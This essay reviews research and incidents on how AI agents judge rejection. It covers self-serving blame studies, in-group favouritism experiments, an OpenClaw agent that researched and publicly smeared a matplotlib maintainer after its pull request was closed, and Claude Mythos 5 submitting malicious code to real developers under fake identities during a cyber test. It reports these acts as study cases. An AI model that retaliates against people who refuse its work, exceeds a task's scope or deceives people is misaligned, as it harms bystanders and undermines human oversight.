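Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge the same failure differently when it is their own, in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. Actor-observer asymmetry is the idea from social psychology that people blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's. In a software example, the agent that wrote some code blames the server for a timeout, while the agent reviewing it blames the code.

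The evidence for this idea in people is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 173 studies and found almost no asymmetry overall, although it did appear for negative events, the kind relevant here.

Li's team had GPT-5.1 write 200 records of failed work for their Ambiguous Failure Benchmark, covering ten areas, including coding, translation and customer service. They told it to leave the cause of each failure open. In half of the records an agent works for a human user, and in the other half one agent carries out another's plan. Each tested model judged every record twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside auditor, with only the role in the prompt changed. The model had to attribute the failure to either an internal cause, such as faulty logic, or an external one, such as vague instructions.

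Li and colleagues report how often the two verdicts differed and in which direction. Adding up their categories gives the share of failures that each model blamed on the agent that did the work:

| Model | User's task, judging itself | User's task, judging another | Planner's task, judging itself | Planner's task, judging another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95% | 99% | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 94% | 43% | 56% |
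| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 96% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 96% | 39% | 62% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 92% | 32% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Every model blamed the agent less when it was playing that agent. Random wavering on hard cases can't explain this, because it would move verdicts equally in both directions. In the planner cases, DeepSeek shifted blame away from itself 31 times and toward itself only 8 times. GPT-5.1's shift on users' tasks was small, with 5 cases away from itself and 1 toward, and could be chance.

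Whether the other party was a person mattered even more. When the alternative was to blame a human user, the models mostly blamed the agent, and GPT-5.1 did so almost every time. When the alternative was to blame another agent's plan, they divided the blame much more evenly. The two halves used different cases, which may explain some of the gap. If the models do defer to humans, an agent should be slower to accuse a human maintainer, although a maintainer who rejects its work isn't the user it is serving.

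The benchmark's external causes did not include ill will. An agent that blames vague instructions protects its self-image, if it has one, without accusing anyone. The models also had no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient, as GPT-4 often did in Strachan's neutral stories. The benchmark does show that an agent judging its own closed pull request will look for an outside cause more readily than a neutral reader would, and one cause it might consider is the maintainer.

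### Training an agent to judge both ways

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the bias with a training method they call ReTAS, which teaches the model to write out its reasoning in three steps. The model first gives the explanation its role biases it toward, then checks that explanation against the evidence, and finally decides on a cause and a corrective action.

Training needs failures with a known cause, so the team used a two-stage task. One stage retrieves documents or database tables, and the next answers a question from them. If the retrieved material lacked something essential, the failure was external to the answering agent. If the material was sufficient and the answer was still wrong, the failure was internal. GPT-5.1 wrote two sets of example reasoning for every question, one starting from a defensive agent and one from a critical reviewer, and both had to reach the same verdict.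 A small model, Qwen3-4B, learned from these examples and then practised with reinforcement learning, where its reward was

reward = format + 2 × correct cause + 4 × correct answer.

The table compares the trained model with the same model given only prompts. A self-serving shift means the model blames circumstances when it acts as the agent, but blames the agent when it acts as the reviewer.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct cause, finance questions | Self-serving shifts, finance questions | Correct cause, database questions | Self-serving shifts, database questions |
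|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to take both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Prompted to use the three steps | 57.6% | 14.1% | 45.8% | 15.6% |
| Trained with ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

The gains on finance questions are large, and some carried over to the benchmark's 100 planner cases, where a model trained only on finance questions made 11 self-serving shifts, compared with 29 for the untrained model. Prompting alone produced a good part of the improvement, which matters for operators who can't retrain a model. Adding only a critical reviewer was less reliable. In a simulated sales negotiation, it cut the selling agent's total profit from $157 to $135, while the three-step prompt raised it to $168.

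The database results are weaker than they look. In 21.9% of cases, the trained model still changed its verdict when its role changed, counting changes in both directions. Reinforcement learning added almost nothing to what the model had learned from the examples. Also, 65% of the database test cases contained no failure, so if the accuracy figure covers all of them, a model that always answered "no error" would have scored higher than the trained one.

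A bigger obstacle to using the method on rejections is that it rewards the model for naming the true cause, and most pull requests are closed without a stated cause. A developer could build training cases from closures that maintainers did explain, hiding the explanation until the agent had given its verdict, but those cases might not represent the unexplained ones.

### Favouring one's own group

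A maintainer's closure can also look like humans as a group rejecting AI. In 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that even meaningless groups can lead people to take sides. In his minimal-group experiments, people divided rewards between two others, knowing only which group each belonged to, and favoured members of their own group.

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 64 GPT-4o-mini agents, each playing a student in one of two groups. Each agent chose one of thirteen columns, which gave points to two other students and none to the agent. In one version, column 1 gave the first student 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave them 12 each, and column 13 gave the first 7 and the second 18.

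When both students came from the same group, whether the agent's own or the other, the average choice was close to column 7. When the first student belonged to the agent's group and the second didn't, the average fell to 4.17. Column 4 gives 15 points to the agent's own side and 9 to the other. In a different version the average fell to 2.84, but the lopsided columns in that version also gave the two students more points in total, so a preference for higher totals may partly explain the drop.

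In the basic experiment, agents didn't discriminate against humans, although the paper's title suggests they do. When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the averages returned to between 6.7 and 7.0. The favouritism came back only after the researchers planted doubts about whether the humans were real.

Wang and colleagues also asked agents to explain their choices. One agent that gave a member of its own group 19 points and took 14 from a member of the other group wrote that it wanted "to support my own group member the most". It said nothing bad about the student who lost points. When the same agent had to choose between two members of the other group, it split the points evenly and said it wanted to recognise both students' efforts.

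Favouring a group when deciding who gets what is different from hostile attribution, which is a belief about why somebody acted. An agent could prefer AI contributors and still think that a maintainer closed its request because of a failing test. It could also suspect malice in a member of its own group. In the allocation task, the other student has done nothing, so no answer could count as hostile attribution.

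### Labels, stakes and history

Even the favouritism depends heavily on the set-up. In October 2026, Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, reported on about 4,400 small societies of agents, run on fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. In the main design, eight agents in two arbitrary groups share out points for ten rounds and then make separate test decisions, dividing ten points between a member of each group. Chen measured

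favouritism = points to own group − points to other group,

and compared it across decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether the agent saw the group labels or a record of the earlier rounds.

When the agent gave up nothing by giving points, as in Wang's task, labels alone were often enough for strong favouritism. GPT-4.1-mini favoured its own group by 6.2 points more when it could see the labels than when it couldn't. The effect fell to 1.8 once the agent could keep points for itself. Across the twelve models with a large effect, the median fell from about 6 to about 2. For GPT-4o-mini, the model Wang used, the effect fell from 2.7 to 1.5. Part of the fall is arithmetic, since points an agent keeps can't go to either group. But deleting the sentence that told the agent it would receive nothing, without adding an option to keep points, also reduced the share of all-or-nothing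 choices from over half to a quarter.

Once giving had a cost, what agents had seen mattered more than group labels. Chen tested this with artificial histories. After a history in which everybody shared equally, favouritism nearly vanished. After one in which an agent's own group had favoured the other group, all fifteen OpenAI models also favoured the other group. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, the eleven stronger models gave more to the outsider. Chen concludes that agents conform to the behaviour they observe, and that an individual's record can override a group label. The finding is most reliable for the stronger models, because rewording the prompt removed the effect of history in some smaller ones.

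Three current models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points evenly in almost every society that formed naturally. Astra and Sonnet did favour their own group after reading a history in which each group looked after itself, but Opus barely did.

Chen also wrote histories with real mistreatment. When two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds, agents on most models kept eight or nine of their ten points and gave the offenders almost nothing. They mostly withdrew rather than switching their support to the other group. The task let them withhold points but not take them away, so it can't show whether they would have attacked. Mistreatment by the other group had no consistent effect on favouritism. A public reprimand of the offenders by the rest of the group repaired an agent's attachment to its group better than an apology or repayment did.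 The closest equivalent on GitHub would be a second maintainer telling a rude colleague to stop.

Newcomers did badly even though no one was hostile to them. On most of the stronger models, an agent dividing ten points between an established member and a newcomer gave the newcomer about one. According to Chen, this is because a newcomer "starts with no record, not with hostility", but the newcomer can't see the reason. An agent making its first contribution to a software project is in the same position if the maintainers spend their time on people they know, and it could easily mistake their caution for contempt.

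### When the prompt supplies a motive

An operator can use a prompt to tell an agent what kind of people it is dealing with before anyone has acted. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated a hunter-gatherer society of agents prompted with different moral outlooks. The selfish prompt stressed the agent's own survival and reproduction but contained no instruction to attack anyone. In one run with scarce food, a selfish agent noticed that another agent was also selfish, called it "same type, most dangerous" and attacked it without provocation. The victim never hit back and kept trying to arrange joint hunts.

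Zhou and colleagues suggest that the selfish outlook left the agent with no category for a teammate. Such attacks were rare, and the agent had some basis for seeing a threat, since rivals for scarce food may really be one. But agents with a cooperative outlook did something similar. In the first round, one proposed eliminating both selfish agents because of their visible labels. A persona file that describes maintainers as gatekeepers could likewise supply the agent with a motive to assume whenever a maintainer gives no reason for a closure.

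### Do these experiments invite conflict?

Zhou's agents faced scarcity, Li's had to blame someone or something, and Anthropic's had tasks that couldn't all succeed. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that the researchers in the shared-machine study supplied both the contradictory tasks and the administrator rights that made lockouts possible, two conditions that rarely occur together in ordinary use. The study also tested only Claude models. Its percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents fight in real deployments.

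The objection is right about frequency, but the set-up doesn't fully explain how the agents behaved. All the Claude models faced the same contradictory tasks and had the same powers, yet Mythos 5 nearly always reached a truce and the older models seldom did. The tasks also didn't require an agent to assume obstruction before finding out who else was using the machine.

Another of Anthropic's experiments gives the objection more support. Up to 80 agents built a game together, with a shared forum and a common goal. In the largest runs, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, few of which were merged. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them. These two models had escalated most on the shared machine, but Anthropic reports no sabotage in this experiment, so blocked work alone evidently didn't provoke them.

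The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. Chen's method of changing one thing at a time would help. For example, some episodes could give the three migrating agents a message board, and others could remove their administrator rights. Removing those rights would also make the experiment more like GitHub, where an outside contributor can't lock a maintainer out of a project but can still write publicly about the maintainer.

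## The matplotlib case: an agent's attack on a maintainer who declined its code

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work on its own. OpenClaw had come out about two weeks earlier.

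### From a beginner's issue to an apology

The dispute began with an issue, GitHub's term for a public note about a bug or a possible improvement. Shambaugh had noticed that matplotlib could run slightly faster if it combined arrays of numbers with a different function. He measured the gain, described the solution and left the coding to somebody else. Shambaugh said this took longer than making the change himself. The issue had the label "good first issue", which marks easy tasks that a project reserves for new programmers learning to contribute.

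Rathbun took the task. According to its blog post of 10 February, *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), the agent first replaced the slow function in all 52 places, across 20 files. Matplotlib's automated tests failed almost immediately, because the slow function and its replacement handle arrays of different shapes differently. The agent then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In the post, which is mild and self-critical, Rathbun wrote that it should have tested the code before submitting it and would now wait for a review.

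Shambaugh closed the request without reviewing the code. His message, which the blogger DeepakNess reproduces, noted that Rathbun was an OpenClaw agent according to its own website. It then referred to the discussion under the issue and ended "this issue is intended for human contributors. Closing." Matplotlib also had a general policy requiring a human in the loop who could show that they understood any new code. The maintainers had adopted it because they could not review all the poor contributions that coding agents were producing.

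About 30 minutes later, by DeepakNess's estimate, the agent commented on the closed request, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and linking to a new blog post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". To write the post, the agent had searched Shambaugh's contribution history and looked for personal information about him elsewhere online.

The agent soon published a second hostile post, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), written as a work report. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent recorded that it had written a "scathing blog post" and made it permanently public. It listed the commands it had used, some under the comment "Research the target", and included "Research is weaponizable" among its lessons. It planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and collect further incidents to argue for the rights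 of AI contributors.

Shambaugh replied to the agent on the pull request. He said that a public accusation of prejudice was an inappropriate response to having a pull request closed, and that the agent should have asked for an explanation first. He added that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off.

Mossdorf's *WTF*, written for the German technology site heise, reports that the agent published an apology titled "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned" a day after the attack. The agent admitted crossing a line and promised to read project guidelines more carefully and to write about the work, not the people. The passages Mossdorf quotes concern the agent's conduct, so they don't show whether it had changed its mind about Shambaugh's motive. The first hostile post stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

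Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's GitHub account became inactive.

### How a stated reason became an invented one

Unlike most rejections of agents' code, this one came with a reason. The agent reported it correctly and then went well beyond it:

| What the agent claimed | What supported the claim |
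|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because an AI had submitted it | His closing message |
| Nobody reviewed the code on its technical merits | His closing message, which has no technical comments |
| Shambaugh had decided that AI agents aren't welcome | Partly the policy, but that belonged to the project and allowed AI-written code if a person took part |
| Shambaugh was a hypocrite, because he contributes speed improvements himself | His contributions, though the closure had nothing to do with speed |
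| The request threatened him and made him doubt his own value | Nothing |
| He was protecting his "little fiefdom" | Only that he had hidden other bots' comments, which a maintainer might also do to keep a discussion readable |

The agent connected the facts to the motive it invented by accusing Shambaugh of hypocrisy. It had found that the project merged a 25% speed improvement by Shambaugh, and compared this with its own 36% improvement. Its arithmetic was right, since in its measurements the time for one operation fell from 20.63 to 13.18 millionths of a second. But Shambaugh had objected to who submitted the code, not to its speed, so the comparison didn't reveal a double standard about speed. It could show only that matplotlib treated people and agents differently, which was already plain from the closing message.

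The agent then attributed the difference to fear. Shambaugh quotes the passage, which opens with "Here's what I think actually happened" and presents Shambaugh's supposed thoughts in quotation marks, among them "what's my value?" A few lines later, the agent dropped the "I think" and concluded "It's insecurity, plain and simple." In *Two Hours of War*, it restated the motive as a fact and listed "Gatekeeping is real" among the things it had learned. An agent that rereads its own posts could apply that lesson in its next dispute.

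The closure was very weak evidence of fear because the policy called for it whatever Shambaugh felt. Suppose the agent had started with a 2% estimate that he felt threatened. Suppose also that a threatened maintainer would certainly have closed the request, and that an untroubled one following the policy would have closed it 99% of the time. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he felt threatened after the closure is

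0.02 × 1 / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0202.

The estimate rises from 2% to 2.02%. The agent could object that the policy itself came from fear of AI, but a group of maintainers' reasons for adopting a rule would not show how the one who applied it privately felt.

### What the agent could have known

The agent had access to plenty of evidence that the rejection had an ordinary motive. The closing message gave one and pointed to a discussion the agent could read. The policy was also public, in the project's contributor guide. The agent's post of 10 February mentions looking for more "good first issue" tasks "to build experience", so the agent knew about the label and understood that these tasks exist for learners, although it counted itself as one.

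The issue itself was the best evidence against the "fiefdom" theory. Shambaugh had found the improvement, measured it and explained how to make it, then invited a stranger to implement it and take the credit. Someone guarding his position as the project's performance expert would be unlikely to do that. The agent had studied the issue before writing its code. While researching "the target", it also searched for issues and pull requests that Shambaugh had written, which should have turned up the same issue again.

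The agent's own work had also shown why maintainers might be wary of AI contributions. Its first attempt had broken the tests, and it had written that "Mechanical replacements are dangerous". In the hostile post the next day, it stressed that Shambaugh's reason for closing the request was not that the code was wrong or broke anything. That was true of the final version, but the failed first attempt was a small example of why AI contributions can need extra checking, which the policy was meant to limit.

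Some evidence emerged only after the attack, so it doesn't make the agent's inference about Shambaugh any worse than it already was. Shambaugh explained at more length why the project keeps some tasks for beginners, and the maintainers discussed the change itself. They decided they wouldn't have merged it from anyone, because the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running the code. That decision undermines the agent's claim that matplotlib lost something valuable, but it can't justify the closure after the fact, since nobody had reached it when Shambaugh closed the request.

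Shambaugh's patient reply on the pull request is further evidence that he felt no malice toward the agent, but the agent couldn't have used it because it also came after the post.

### "Don't stand down"

The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could help with scientific software. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator says the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. It used several models from different providers so that no single company could see everything it did. The operator had told it to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, and schedule most of this work itself.

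The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work and to document its dealings with people on GitHub, because reading a blog was more convenient than receiving messages. An agent with these instructions would probably have written publicly about the closure even if it had taken the decision well, so publishing a post is poor evidence of hostility. The agent's research into Shambaugh's life and its claims about his character are much better evidence.

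According to the operator, supervision consisted of replies of five to ten words, typically messages like "what code did you fix?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claims to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the negative reactions. That message and the criticism on GitHub may each have prompted the apology.

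The agent's persona file, which OpenClaw calls SOUL.md, opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" The corresponding lines in OpenClaw's standard file are "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Several instructions in Rathbun's file could have affected how it handled a refusal:

- "Don't stand down" comes with the advice that if the agent is right, it's right, and that it shouldn't let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. A refusal can easily look like bullying to a reader with this instruction.
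- "Have strong opinions" includes an order to stop hedging and "Commit to a take". When a motive is unclear, hedging is usually the correct answer.
- "Champion Free Speech" could make a public attack look like a matter of principle.

The file also contains instructions that should have prevented the attack. Under "Be resourceful", it tells the agent to read the documentation and check the context, which would have led it to matplotlib's policy. It recommends "Charm over cruelty", and under "The Only Real Rule" it forbids the agent to be an asshole, though two sentences later it adds "Everything else is fair game."

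The agent's behaviour fits the combative lines in its persona file but violates the others, so the file can't fully explain it. Even "Don't stand down" applies only when the agent is right. Rathbun was right that its code ran faster in its own measurements, and it acted as though that made it right about the closure and about Shambaugh. Identifying afterwards which line caused the attack is guesswork. Only experiments that vary persona instructions can test whether a line like "Don't stand down" makes agents more likely to interpret rejection as hostile.

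Shambaugh was most struck by how ordinary the file is. It is a page of plain English with no instruction to harm anyone. It also contains no jailbreaks, the elaborate prompts people often use to get around a model's safety training and make it misbehave.

It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise the text as it learns who it is, and Rathbun's operator could not tell Shambaugh when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed. The agent spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and might have picked up ideas there. But "Your a scientific programming God!" and "1st ammendment" contain mistakes that a person is more likely to make than a language model. In a later post, the agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

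### Who was responsible for the attack

Shambaugh considered three scenarios and gave odds for each:

| Scenario | Odds | Main evidence that Shambaugh gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night for 59 hours, research and long posts produced too fast for a person, the operator's denial, the combative persona file, and an apology with no further attacks |
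| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous operator whose story nobody can check, a half-hearted apology, six days of silence, and possible motives such as attention or trolling |
| A person posing as an AI wrote the attack or had a chatbot write it | 5% | The lack of any known precedent, and a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook |

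The evidence against a human impostor is strong. Shambaugh collected the account's public activity and found that it ran at regular intervals from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The code, the attack and the apology all fell within that stretch, with the attack about eight hours in. The agent's posts use straight apostrophes and have the headings, lists and dashes typical of AI writing. The operator's statement uses curly apostrophes, has spelling mistakes and wanders.

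Little of this helps establish whether the operator ordered the attack. An agent told to write an angry reply would also work through the night, research quickly and produce AI prose. Simon Willison, a programmer who linked to Shambaugh's account on his blog, thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such an attack unprompted, but added that prompting one to do it would be trivial.

The evidence about the operator's role is weaker. The operator's denial is self-serving. The agent wrote that the operator told it only after the incident not to waste time arguing with maintainers. But in the same comment it claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh considers the comment too confused to rely on. The persona file in the operator's statement matches the one the agent posted, apart from a few lines missing at the end, but the operator could publish on the agent's blog and might have written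 both.

The agent's behaviour after the attack is better evidence of whether a person was directing it. It apologised soon afterwards, which someone who had ordered it to cause trouble would probably not have allowed. The hostile post also stayed up, though someone managing the apology would probably have taken it down. Neither point is decisive, since an operator could have ordered the attack, been alarmed by the reaction and told the agent to apologise.

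Shambaugh's odds make autonomy 3.75 times as likely as an order from the operator. A reader who first thought the two equally likely would agree with him only if the evidence were 3.75 times as probable under autonomy as under an order. The clues above could plausibly provide that much evidence, which is moderate, but a reader who thinks a person directs most strange behaviour by agents could reasonably put the probability of autonomy below 75%.

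One commenter on Shambaugh's post about the operator doubted that the agent had acted alone, because the attack differed so much in tone from the rest of its blog. The commenter suggested that the operator may have been role-playing through the agent and taken the character's rejection personally. The tone did change, since the agent's post of 10 February was modest. But Shambaugh closed the pull request between the two posts, and an agent primed to resist bullying might have changed its tone at that point without the operator's help.

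There is also some doubt about who wrote a later comment under Shambaugh's first account of the case. WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg reproduces it in his post *Misaligned PRs* (ma.tt, 2026). The writer, signing as MJ Rathbun, complained of a smear campaign and told Shambaugh "I'm a better code artisan than you will ever be!" Mullenweg thought it looked like a real comment from an autonomous bot, but noted that people now worry about humans posing as bots. The misspellings "campain" and "wether" are uncharacteristic of the agent's blog posts. If the agent did write the comment, it is hard to reconcile with the agent's promise to stop writing about people.

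To Shambaugh, it makes little difference which scenario is true. Either an agent attacked someone who obstructed it, or one person with an agent can now harass strangers easily and anonymously. That is a fair conclusion for a potential victim. But the distinction is important for judging whether agents misread rejections, because if the operator ordered the attack, the theory about Shambaugh's insecurity may have been the operator's.

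Even if the agent attacked Shambaugh autonomously, it could have been playing the defiant programmer described in its persona file, without forming any judgment about him. Its actions matched its words. It investigated him, published the accusation, brought it to his attention and planned to watch for his response. An agent that saw him as an opponent would be expected to do these things, but so would one that was playing the role consistently.

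### Judging the code or the coder

The agent's central demand, "Judge the code, not the coder", has a serious argument behind it. Matplotlib's users benefit from faster code whoever wrote it, and a maintainer who closes a request without reading it can't know what the project is giving up. The agent's final version had passed the tests, and Mullenweg, who has run a large open-source project for many years, wrote that he would probably have accepted it.

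A reader named John commented under Shambaugh's second post that a human contributor would also have been angry to do the work and then hear that the project didn't want it. He thought that a rejection based on the code's performance would have avoided the whole dispute. It might have, but when Shambaugh closed the request, the maintainers hadn't yet decided that the performance gain was too fragile to be worth the effort.

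The case for the closure is that the project wanted more from this issue than faster code. The issue was meant to bring in a new contributor, and Shambaugh had spent extra time preparing it for that reason. If an agent completes the task, a newcomer can no longer learn from doing it. An experienced programmer who took it would do the same harm, so this part of the objection isn't specific to AI. Shambaugh's description of agents as "ephemeral" is more debatable, because Rathbun kept notes on what it learned. But those notes were unlikely to make it a substitute for the long-term human volunteer the maintainers hoped to recruit.

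Who wrote the code can also matter for reasons unrelated to quality or prejudice. For example, Mullenweg noted that if nobody can hold copyright in AI-generated work, it is unclear whether an agent can license its code to the project.

All of this is a dispute about policy, and a reasonable observer could side with the agent. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent put its policy proposal, "Judge code on merit, not contributor identity," almost side by side with a claim about Shambaugh's motives, "This is ego and insecurity, not project protection." People can debate the proposal without knowing what Shambaugh felt, by comparing the benefits of faster code with the work of reviewing it. Even if the agent were entirely right about the policy, that would not make its claim about his motives true.

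The word "prejudice" can describe either a rule or a person's motives. A defender could call matplotlib's rule prejudiced because it sorts contributions by their source, without suggesting that any maintainer is malicious. But the agent used the word about Shambaugh personally, in a post with his name in the title.

The agent could have limited its complaint to the policy. It could have asked why the rule existed or taken its case to the other maintainers, an option it listed only after publishing the attack. The defenders have a point here too. Shambaugh's reply invited questions but also asked AI agents not to lobby the maintainers about their AI policy, so an agent that complied could get an explanation but had little say in changing the rule. The agent therefore had a legitimate complaint about the process, but not about Shambaugh's character.

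Shambaugh also treats the attack as a kind of blackmail, meant to shame him into accepting the code. The link the agent posted in a public comment on the closed request did put pressure on him. But the agent didn't offer, in that comment or in *Two Hours of War*, to withdraw the accusation in return for a merge, and its list of next steps doesn't mention getting the request reopened. "Retaliation" fits the evidence better than "blackmail", though the agent may have wanted both revenge and a merge.

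### How the public took it

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent. Commenters usually did so where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where they had read his account or the full GitHub discussion. We would expect this pattern if the accusation persuaded people mainly by leaving out the policy and the purpose of the issue.

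The figure is the maintainer's impression of comments about himself, and he didn't describe any systematic count. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* states it more broadly, as roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy. The people in that quarter may not all have believed the claims about his motives, since a reader could support merging the code and still dislike the attack.

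The news coverage added a second set of fabrications when the technology site Ars Technica published an article with quotations that Shambaugh had never written or spoken. He guessed that someone had asked a chatbot for quotes from his blog, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot had made them up. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotes, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh says that readers knew whom to hold responsible at Ars Technica but not for the attack itself, because the agent's operator was unknown.

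### What a single case can establish

The public record shows that an account run at least largely by an agent had its pull request closed politely, with a reason, and then publicly accused the maintainer by name of a discreditable motive it had invented. If Shambaugh's estimate of the odds is roughly right, probably nobody ordered the agent to do this. This one case is enough to show that an agent can read hostility into a rejection and attack a real person outside the laboratory.

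The case gives almost no information about how often agents attack people who reject their code. People heard of Rathbun because it attacked someone, while agents that accept a rejection don't make the news. Even a very rare reaction would produce cases like this one. If projects rejected a fifth of the roughly 930,000 agent requests in Nakashima's collection, and one rejection in 10,000 led to an attack (both rates are invented), there would be about 19 attacks.

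The hostile posts can't be attributed to a particular model either, because the operator switched between several without naming them. A different model may have written the modest post of the day before. If so, the switch might have contributed to the change in tone, along with the closure.

Private logs could settle much of this by showing which model was running, what the operator had sent before the attack, what the agent wrote in its reasoning between reading the closing message and starting its research, and which lines the persona file contained at that moment. Shambaugh asked for the file's history while he was still looking for the operator, but he received only one version.

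Researchers could still recreate the closure without the logs. They could give several models Rathbun's persona file, the original issue and the closing message, run each model many times, and then repeat the runs with OpenClaw's standard file. If models often invented a motive for the maintainer under Rathbun's file but rarely under the standard one, that would suggest the file contributed to the attack. If they rarely did so under either file, chance, an untested model or the operator would become a more likely explanation.

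## Other disputes between agents and the people who moderate them

The matplotlib agent received a polite explanation for a refusal, but it invented a bad motive for the refusal and published the accusation. Two other disputes from 2026 are documented well enough to check for the same pattern. In one, an AI model protested when people warned that its code was malicious. In the other, Wikipedia editors blocked an agent, which then complained about how they had treated it.

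### A protest against a correct warning

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute used capture-the-flag challenges to test how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. In these challenges, a model has to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had left the models connected to the real internet and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous operations. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, and Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that this affected real people and organisations.

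Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) summarises Anthropic's findings about the worst run. The instructions had mistakenly prohibited the intended route to the data. Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods, failed, and decided that a GitHub project run by developers unconnected to the test offered a way in. It submitted malicious code to the project and wrote to the maintainers while posing as a person. After an outside developer warned them about the code, the model invented another person to vouch for it. The maintainers never accepted the code, and the model was still pressing them when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed.

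Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that during this exchange the model told a maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair". It isn't clear whether the warning came from the maintainer or the outside developer, but it was correct in either case.

### Mistaking a person for part of the test

Mythos 5's documented mistake about the maintainer was about whether the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if the test's designers had invented them.

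To find out how the model had reached that view, the institute's researchers recreated the situation in simulation and asked it whether the maintainer was real. Many of its reasons were invalid. The project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, from which Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such a file. It also treated the maintainer's public invitation to contribute as bait, and in one answer called the project "a designed lure". Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

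The model argued, among other things, that a legitimate exercise would never depend on attacking an uninvolved stranger, so the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. The premise is sensible, but the conclusion follows only if the attack was also part of the exercise. A more careful reasoner could have started from the same premise and concluded that the designers probably did not intend the attack.

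Järviniemi's team also tested whether better information would stop the attack. When a long task fills a model's working memory, the model continues from a summary of its progress. The team took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and outside the scope of the test. Bot Mutiny gives the figures for similar replays that Anthropic ran.

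| Starting point and change | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Early in the run, nothing changed (Anthropic) | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Early, with a note in its reasoning that real people might be harmed (Anthropic) | Began the attack in 13% |
| Middle or late in the attack, nothing changed (Anthropic) | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Middle or late, with text showing that the developers were real (Anthropic) | Stopped by itself in 5% |
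| Just before submitting the code, with 16 clarifications (the institute) | Continued in all 25 replays |
| The same, with an added order not to attack (the institute) | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Information about the maintainer made a large difference before the attack began and almost none afterwards, when only a direct order stopped the model most of the time. The model understood the clarifications but attacked anyway. With about four of them in place, it would usually say, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

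The trend within each replay is even harder to explain as an honest mistake. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to tell the researchers that the maintainer was simulated. A judge model checked what Mythos 5 had observed during that time. The judge found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 replays, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. An agent updating on the evidence would have become less confident that the maintainer was simulated, or its confidence would not have changed.

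Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, in which the model favours whichever conclusion lets it finish its task. They consider this explanation likely but not established, since they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. If they are right, the mechanism could matter for ordinary rejections too. Concluding that the maintainer wasn't real gave Mythos 5 a reason to disregard a refusal, and concluding that the maintainer is insecure would give a rejected coding agent one as well. No experiment has yet shown that the same mechanism produces both conclusions.

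### Was the protest a misreading or a tactic?

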